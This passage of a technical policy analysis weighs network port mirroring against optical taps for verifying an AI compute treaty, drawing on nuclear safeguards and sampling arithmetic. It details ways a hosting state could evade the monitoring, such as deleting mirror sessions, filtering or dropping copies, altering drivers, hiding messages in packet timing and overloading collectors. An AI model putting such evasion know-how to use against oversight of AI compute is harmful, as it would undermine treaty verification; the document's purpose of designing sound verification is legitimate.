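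Cankaya considers seals a useful extra layer but doubts they will give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future. A state can practice on copies of the equipment until it can open the enclosure without leaving a trace. Cankaya therefore wants random seal inspections and continuous monitoring of who enters the data center, which devices they touch and how the verifier's equipment is cabled. Cankaya also wants any guards to come from diverse backgrounds.

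Locks and cameras can't stop a remote command. A host could follow every physical rule and still delete a mirroring session from an office in another city, so sealing a switch adds little protection against misuse if remote access to it is unrestricted.

### Three ways to divide control

To combine these safeguards, the host could keep running its switches and provide attestation, the parties could control the mirror jointly, or the verifier could supply the switches.

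| | Host-run switch with attestation | Joint control | Switch supplied by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the mirror alone | Host | Neither party, if the controls work | Verifier |
| What the verifier still has to trust | Running software, driver, chip and host's staff | Driver, chip and the controls on access | Its own supply chain and the host's physical access |
| What the host still has to trust | Collector and the handling of logs | Collector and the verifier's promptness in approving changes | Every part of a switch that carries its live traffic |
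| Work before inspections can begin | Least, if the switches have TPMs | New approval system, seals and procedures | New switches, inspections and possibly a stop in operations |

A host-run switch with attestation is the easiest option to set up, because it requires no new equipment on the live links if the switches already have TPMs and suitable software. It would suit a regulator that generally trusts the companies it supervises and mainly worries about mistakes, outside intruders or a few dishonest employees. It is weak between hostile states, because the host's legitimate administrators can still change the mirror settings after the switch starts.

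If the host and verifier control the switch jointly, the host can't openly delete a mirroring session. Secretly altering the switch's operating system also becomes riskier if the verifier can inspect the switch without warning. Joint control also helps establish who caused a gap in the copied traffic. If both parties approved the settings and the switch hasn't restarted, a sudden loss of copies from one connection is harder to blame on a careless administrator. The disadvantages are constant paperwork and new disputes over whether the verifier is delaying repairs or the host is inventing emergencies.

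A verifier that supplies the switch has the most control over the mirror, but the host must then send its live traffic through a rival state's equipment. On an unencrypted network, the switch could read gradients and perhaps model weights, and it might leak them through a hidden radio or a message concealed in ordinary traffic. State-sponsored intruders have already used the mirror function for espionage, according to the 2025 advisory on Chinese intrusions.

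Sabotage may worry the host even more. Cankaya estimates that a block of 256 chips answering users' questions could earn about $100,000 per day. At that rate, stopping 100,000 chips for an hour would cost about $1.6 million. A malicious switch could also do less obvious damage by dropping a few packets at bad moments, slowing every chip that waits for them. In a crisis, the verifier might be able to shut down the whole cluster.

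The host could ask for open designs and take some of the switches apart. Suppose the verifier delivers 20 switches and the host dismantles two at random. If the verifier had modified all 20, a thorough examination would reveal the tampering. If it had modified only one, the host would have a 10 percent chance of picking that switch. The risk of a scandal might be enough to deter the verifier, but a host worried about a shutdown might not accept a 90 percent chance of missing the modified switch. The examination could also miss a change inside the chip.

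The optical splitter that Cankaya recommends for watching a tap's output would be of little use for a switch. It works for a tap because the tap sends out only a few hashes, which the host can recompute, and can't interfere with the live link. A switch has dozens of fast outputs, all carrying the host's own traffic, and the host would have to monitor every one. Even then, a splitter wouldn't stop the switch from dropping packets.

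For these reasons, a verifier-supplied switch seems unrealistic for the compute fabric of a rival state. It could be acceptable on a slow link, such as one to a server that handles only inspection data, where a failure would do little harm. Joint control is better for the fabric, provided the verifier also has independent taps on some links. If the parties can't agree on that, they could use the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose for a data center's outside connections. This gateway doesn't require both parties to trust the same processor.

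### The precedent in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have also had to consider whether to use the operator's equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Euratom in the European Union, check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. According to the European Commission's page on the *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, their safeguards normally depend on measurements fully independent of the operator's. But a nuclear plant already has many scales, scanners and sensors for its own work, and installing a second set for inspectors can be expensive or impractical.

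The Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) is meant to let inspectors use the operator's instruments without relying on the operator's computers. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed it with the European Commission. A small box on the cable between an instrument and the operator's computer copies the data, signs and encrypts the copy, and sends it to the inspectors' computer. Electrical isolation keeps the inspectors' equipment from disturbing the instrument or the operator's system.

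The requirements closely resemble those for a mirror. The inspector needs a true and complete copy, while the operator needs to know that the box won't put the plant at unacceptable risk.

Sandia and Euratom tested EDAS in 2015 at the Springfields nuclear fuel plant in England. They connected it to a barcode scanner and a scale at a portal where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave. The scanner identified each cylinder and the scale gave its weight, so inspectors could compare the data with the operator's declarations. During the trial, the box lost the correct time whenever it lost power. A signature on data with the wrong time would still be valid, and a switch's signed quotes or time stamps could have the same problem.

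EDAS is more like a cable tap than a port mirror because of where it copies the data. Its designers preferred to connect it as close to the sensor as possible, before the operator's software could change the data. A port mirror makes its copy inside the operator's own device, following rules that the operator's software sets.

Even EDAS can't guarantee that the instrument's readings are correct. If the operator adjusts a scale to show the wrong weight, the EDAS box will sign the wrong weight. Inspectors can test a scale with a known weight, much as a verifier can test a mirror with known packets. But a scale produces very little data. The later version of EDAS handled at most 15 megabits per second, so a comparable box for one full 400 Gb/s link would need to be more than 26,000 times as fast.

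Nuclear agencies have shown interest in this kind of evidence while keeping their own instruments. In its research plan for 2012 to 2023, the IAEA gave high urgency to developing secure ways to use operators' systems. *Field trial of the enhanced data authentication system (EDAS)* (2017) presents the copied data as a complement to inspectors' own equipment, useful for explaining anomalies and as a backup. Mirrored traffic could have the same role in an AI data center. If a tap recorded an unexplained burst, mirrors on nearby switches might show which servers sent it. If a tap failed, the mirrors could provide some evidence until inspectors replaced the tap.

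## Which treaty checks mirrored traffic can support

The nuclear precedent suggests a supporting role for mirrored traffic, but the size of that role depends on what the treaty restricts. An inspector could use the copies in five ways, which make very different demands on the switch. The figures in the table are for Cankaya's 256-chip block unless another size is listed.

| Use | Traffic to copy | Loss it can bear | What the verifier has to trust |
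|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record of the uplinks | About 0.8 Gb/s while the chips answer prompts | Almost none | Every route out passes a monitored port, and the switch copies every packet |
| Record of storage traffic | About 1.5 Tb/s on average | About 0.1% at random to identify a model, almost none to rule out others | The same, for every route to the disks |
| Headers only | Up to 4 Tb/s | Heavy, if random | Servers write honest addresses, and the host doesn't filter the copies |
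| Total volume | At most 1 Gb/s each way for a 72-chip pod, under one proposal | Heavy, if random | No unmonitored links, and no filtering |
| Random samples of the compute fabric | About 20 Gb/s | A few percent, if random | The host can't predict or influence the choice |

### The uplinks

Traffic volume is lowest where traffic leaves the building. Cankaya estimates that a data center with 200,000 chips that only answers prompts exchanges about 600 Gb/s with the outside world, which would fit on a single 800 Gb/s analyzer port. Cankaya treats this as a minimum because other traffic could be much larger. At 100 times the volume, a complete mirror would need 75 such ports.

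Scher and Thiergart suggest that the parties jointly monitor this traffic to reduce the risk that someone improperly moves model weights. Detecting the results of secret work is harder. Cankaya considers a cluster of 100,000 chips that produces about 100 million tokens per second. Getting 0.1 percent of that output past the inspectors would take 1.6 to 3.2 Mb/s. If the cluster's uplinks carry 300 Gb/s, the hidden output could be as little as one part in 190,000 of the traffic, so the mirror would have to lose less than about 0.0005 percent of the copies.

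A leak can be too slow to matter. MIRI calculates that leaking a model with 70 billion weights at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years.

Even a mirror that loses no packets only copies traffic. Unlike the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, it can't scrub the headers and timing in which a prover could hide messages. A collector could store the headers for later study, but the queue at the analyzer port makes the recorded timing less precise.

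Active taps for the uplinks are also cheap. Cankaya estimates that the materials would cost about $885,000, or 0.01 percent of the cost of a 200,000-chip data center, even if traffic were 100 times the estimate. Mirroring is therefore useful on the uplinks mainly in the weeks before the taps arrive.

### Storage traffic

Traffic on storage links can reveal which models and datasets a cluster loads. Cankaya's block has 128 storage ports of 200 Gb/s, or 25.6 Tb/s in total. Using figures from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Cankaya assumes an average load of 6 percent of capacity, or about 1.5 Tb/s, with peaks near full speed on individual links.

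Cankaya would provide hashing equipment for about 3 Tb/s per block and share it among several blocks. The prover would have to avoid filling all its storage links at once, and the taps could show whether it did. Four 800 Gb/s analyzer ports could carry the same 3 Tb/s, but mirrors can't share capacity as easily because each switch's copies have to leave through its own analyzer ports. A busy switch can therefore lose copies while its neighbor's analyzer ports are idle.

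Because a single missing packet prevents a hash from matching, the collector should hash a model in small blocks. With 1-megabyte blocks and random packet loss of 0.1 percent, about 78 percent of the blocks arrive complete, which is more than enough to recognize a declared model.

Showing that the cluster loaded nothing else is much harder. If the verifier accepts an unexplained loss of 1 percent, about 15 Gb/s of average storage traffic could go unseen. At that rate, a 500-gigabyte model could be loaded undetected in less than five minutes.

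### Headers and total volume

Headers can reveal what kind of data two chips are exchanging during a training job. Jiang and colleagues tested their LLMPrism software, which uses only flow records, on five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each. The software classified each communicating pair of chips as either combining gradients or passing intermediate results from one set of layers to the next. With one minute of records, it classified every pair correctly. Without a step that cleans up noisy data, its accuracy was 96 percent with one minute of records and 99.6 percent with ten.

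Regular gradient exchange is good evidence of training, because copies of a model that only answer prompts have no gradients to combine. However, the users in this test were not trying to disguise their jobs. A prover might object even to truncated copies of packets, because they could reveal how it divides a model among its chips, which can be a trade secret.

Checking a limit on total volume requires less information. The switch's port counters already measure the volume, so a mirror mainly adds a second count that the host can't edit after the copies have left. MIRI acknowledges that the software-only monitor in its experiments, which ran on the prover's machines, would be trivial to fake. The monitor's 15-second readings could also miss short bursts. A collector that counts every copy wouldn't miss them, though it still depends on the host's switch.

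MIRI suggests a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second between servers and an alert if more than 2 gigabytes cross within an hour. DiLoCo, a training method that exchanges data rarely, cut the total traffic of a test run from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and the monitor still detected it. But some permitted work comes close to the limit. Generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second, and loading a model exceeded the limit. Mirrored headers could help distinguish a model load from training, because a model load goes in one direction while gradients go both ways.

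Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a limit of 1 Gb/s in each direction for a pod of 72 chips, averaged over 60 seconds, which is 125 times MIRI's limit. The limit is this high to allow for a pod working at full capacity on prompts full of images. To compensate, the paper proposes giving each pod only enough memory to run a current frontier model and having a router send requests to pods at random. Pods could not then hold a much larger model for training or reliably pass work to one another.

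Lucid Computing estimates that secretly training a model ten times larger than today's frontier models would take at least 350 times as long, or 350 times as many chips. This penalty would shrink in proportion as the bandwidth limit rises, falling to a factor of 35 at 10 Gb/s. An AI model did the underlying analysis, and Lucid Computing has not yet built or tested the design.

Mirroring is well suited to this kind of check. Under Lucid Computing's limit, a switch serving 63 pods would receive at most 63 Gb/s from them in total. If its ports run at 800 Gb/s, one analyzer port can easily carry a copy of all that traffic. If the pods all broke the limit and filled their links, the switch would drop most of the copies, but the analyzer port would still deliver 800 Gb/s, far more than the limit allows. Overload alone therefore can't hide a large violation, but a filter on the mirrored traffic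 or a cable that bypasses the switch could.

Volume limits have gaps too. MIRI notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, consists largely of generating answers and needs relatively little gradient exchange. LoRA, a method that trains only a small fraction of a model's weights, also needs less traffic. Volume can't show which of two models is answering prompts, so a treaty with rules about particular models would need evidence of what the traffic contains.

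### Random samples of the compute fabric

For the compute fabric, Cankaya assumes eight switches with 64 ports of 400 Gb/s each, which together can receive 204.8 Tb/s. Cankaya suggests sampling 0.01 percent of this traffic, which comes to about 20 Gb/s, or about 2.6 Gb/s from each switch. One analyzer port could carry the whole sample. Bursts are not a problem at this sampling rate, because 204.8 Tb/s is already the fabric's full capacity.

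Suppose the switches sample at a tenth of that rate and copy one packet in 100,000 at random. If a transfer takes *n* packets and the switch copies each with probability *p*, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A 1-gigabyte transfer takes 244,000 full-sized packets, and the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 91 percent. The chance is 22 percent for 100 megabytes and nearly 100 percent for 10 gigabytes. Dividing a transfer into smaller pieces doesn't help the prover, since only the total number of packets matters. Randomly losing 5 percent of the copies only lowers the chance for 1 gigabyte from 91 to 90 percent.

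Capturing a packet is easier than finding where in the computation its numbers belong. A full-sized packet can hold 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, which is usually enough to make it unique, though a packet of all zeros can't be matched to any one place. But one training step of Llama 3.1 405B produces 405 billion gradients, and the packet doesn't include the layer or the step. The match may also be inexact, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. In the first half of a ring all-reduce, most packets contain partial sums from several chips, so an inspector would have to re-run all those chips' work.

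Cankaya's proposed labels would make the search much easier by giving the job, layer and step. But if the label is only at the start of a 1-gigabyte transfer, it is in one packet out of 244,000, and a random sample will rarely include it. Either the prover would have to label every packet, or the inspector would have to copy longer stretches of traffic.

The collector could also keep longer stretches of traffic at the same data rate. Each switch could mirror one port at a time, and the collector could keep 6.4 milliseconds of the copied traffic each second. This is still 0.01 percent of capacity, but each stretch can contain 320 megabytes of consecutive traffic. Cankaya points out that one slice of the intermediate results a model stores while answering can identify work on tens of thousands of tokens.

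The disadvantage is that sampling is much less likely to catch any particular transfer. A sample from a random port at a random moment would overlap a 1-gigabyte transfer on a full link only about once in 2,400 times. If a hidden job made such a transfer every ten seconds, the chance of catching at least part of one within a day would still be 97 percent.

These probabilities hold only if the host can't predict or influence which packets the switch copies. If the switch copies exactly every 100,000th packet, the host can put a harmless packet in that position. If the host's software generates the random numbers, the host can read them in advance. The parties could instead produce the numbers jointly, as Cankaya and colleagues propose for their gateway. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither side can choose the result.

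Joint random numbers don't fully solve the problem for a mirror, because the port to copy must be set on the switch before copying starts. A hidden job could use the other 63 ports until the choice changes. The collector can hide from the host which milliseconds it stores, but not which port it receives. An altered driver could also exclude the hidden job's packets from the sample, which would reduce the 91 percent to zero.

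Optical sampling is much better than port mirroring at keeping the choice of sampled links from the prover's equipment. Cankaya proposes putting splitters on all 256 of the block's outgoing links. An optical switch then selects which links to sample after the light has left the live link, so the selection doesn't have to be sent to the prover's equipment.

Verifiers also need something to compare a good sample with, such as a re-run of the declared work. Lucid Computing lists the difficulties of re-running work, including the need for extra chips and a secure place for the model weights, and random differences between runs. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) adds that checking training is arguably harder than checking that chips only run permitted models. Lui still warns against concentrating on the easier task, because it supports a pause on training,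 whereas checking training would let some of it continue. Gradient samples from the compute fabric would matter most for an agreement that allows some training.

### Keeping the prover's secrets

If the verifier receives only hashes, as in Cankaya's designs, the collector has to compute them as fast as the analyzer port delivers traffic.

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* measured how fast a server with a 32-core processor could hash the contents of arriving packets. With 4,096-byte frames at close to 400 Gb/s, a function called AES-GMAC kept up using 16 processor threads. With 64-byte frames, no function kept up and the server lost packets, even though the test equipment couldn't generate enough frames to fill the link. A prover could therefore overload the collector with tiny packets even if the analyzer port had room for them.

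Amodo Design concludes that each hash needs at least 128 bits. On a 400 Gb/s link full of 4,096-byte packets, two different packets would share a 64-bit hash after about seven and a half minutes on average. With 128-bit hashes, this would take about 60,000 years.

AES-GMAC and SipHash, the two fastest hash types in the tests, require a secret key, and neither is safe against someone who knows the key and looks for different data with the same hash. Amodo Design sees the key as a possible advantage, since a prover without it can't forge records. But in Cankaya's design, the prover needs the key, because it recomputes the hashes to check that the verifier's equipment isn't leaking secrets.

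A public function such as SHA-3 avoids this conflict, but the only one Amodo Design tested, BLAKE3, didn't keep up with 4,096-byte frames. Cankaya expects a programmable chip costing about $4,000 to compute SHA-3 at 400 Gb/s using roughly 13 percent of its circuits. A collector built around such chips therefore seems more promising than an ordinary server.

Hashes don't protect data that the verifier can guess. If the collector hashed each short message separately, the verifier could hash millions of likely messages and look for matches. Cankaya proposes cutting the stream at points that make guessing infeasible, for example by combining parts of many messages in one block. The order and timing of the hashes could also carry secrets, so the collector should release them in the order of the traffic and at fixed intervals, over a fiber that the prover monitors with its own splitter.

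In the confidential check of challenged hashes, the prover enters the data behind the hashes into isolated computers that release only an agreed answer. Cankaya suggests that the prover also supply a list of which hashes belong to which files. The verifier doesn't have to trust the list, because a false entry won't match the data.

The prover has to store that data, which for the uplinks of a 256-chip block is a manageable 8 terabytes or so per day at full load. Storing all the traffic on the compute fabric is impractical, and regenerating it later may not work because a single different bit changes the hash. Cankaya suggests that the taps could store the sampled data itself. A collector storing data at 20 Gb/s would accumulate about 220 terabytes of the prover's secrets per day, so it would need much stronger protection than one that keeps only hashes.

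Cryptographic proofs may eventually replace some of these checks. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a particular response came from it, without the verifier having to re-run the prompt. But such a proof covers only the responses the prover presents, so the verifier would still need a complete record of the uplinks to know whether there were others.

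### Mirrors compared with optical taps

| | Mirrors | Passive optical taps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Copper and fiber ports on switches that support mirroring, within their session and port limits | Fiber links with enough light to spare | Taps on the most important fibers, mirrors on other ports |
| Cost | Collectors, and up to half of a switch's ports for complete copies | About 0.3–0.5% of the data center's cost for storage links and 0.2–1.5% for the compute fabric | Depends on the number of taps |
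| Speed of installation | Minutes for the settings, longer for cables and collectors | Months for storage links, possibly years for compute fabrics worldwide | Mirrors first, taps as supplies arrive |
| Trust | The host's switch and its software | The splitter and the recorder | The host's switch, except on tapped links |

Taps provide better evidence than mirroring wherever the parties can install them. A splitter on each fiber of a link provides a separate copy of each direction. With mirroring, a single analyzer port of the same speed as the link can't carry both directions at full load, as the operators of FABRIC, a network research testbed, warn their users.

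Optical splitters divert some of a fiber's light, and not every fiber can spare it. According to Cankaya, the single-mode fibers between blocks can tolerate a splitter that diverts 5 or 10 percent. The cheaper multimode fibers inside many blocks tolerate only 5 percent, and only if the cables run between devices without patch panels. Data from Meta's data centers suggest that even a small loss of light would raise the failure rate across a large fleet. Replacing the optics inside the blocks could cost about 1 percent of the data center's total cost.

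Supply could be the bigger obstacle. Cankaya's estimate comes to about 390,000 optical switches or similar devices to select which fibers to record for about 100 million chips. Manufacturers made about 10,000 optical switches in 2023, and one forecast was for just over 50,000 in 2029, though more recent forecasts are higher. Cankaya therefore expects a treaty to start with the uplinks, add storage links over several months to a year, and reach the compute fabric over several years unless the need is urgent.

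The best argument for mirrors is that they might let some data centers restart sooner under a treaty to pause training. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready today. Such a treaty would then probably mean shutting data centers down until the tools were ready. If mirrors provided even moderate evidence about the inner networks, the parties might agree to restart some data centers before then. The first candidates would be clusters that only answer prompts, where traffic between servers is light and the mirrors should lose few copies.

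Mirrors remain useful once taps are installed. If the host doesn't know which links the verifier is recording, then every time it withholds a mirrored copy, it risks a tap recording showing the missing traffic. The mirrors then extend some of the taps' deterrent effect to links without splitters, including copper links.

NVIDIA warns customers that mirrored traffic "is not guaranteed", so a host can blame the mirror for any gap. Mirrors are also weakest on InfiniBand and NVLink switches, where a cheating prover would most like to work. Baker and colleagues mention a further check that mirrors can't support because they only send copies out. In this check, a tap that can also send data fills most of a cluster's memory with known contents, leaving little room for a hidden job.

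An interim measure can also become permanent. Once mirrors are running and both governments have told their publics that inspections work, neither may want to pay for taps or interrupt its clusters to install them. Taps installed later also can't verify what the mirrors have already recorded. If the treaty allows mirrors temporarily, it should set a date by which taps replace them on the most important links, and limit what the prover may run until then.
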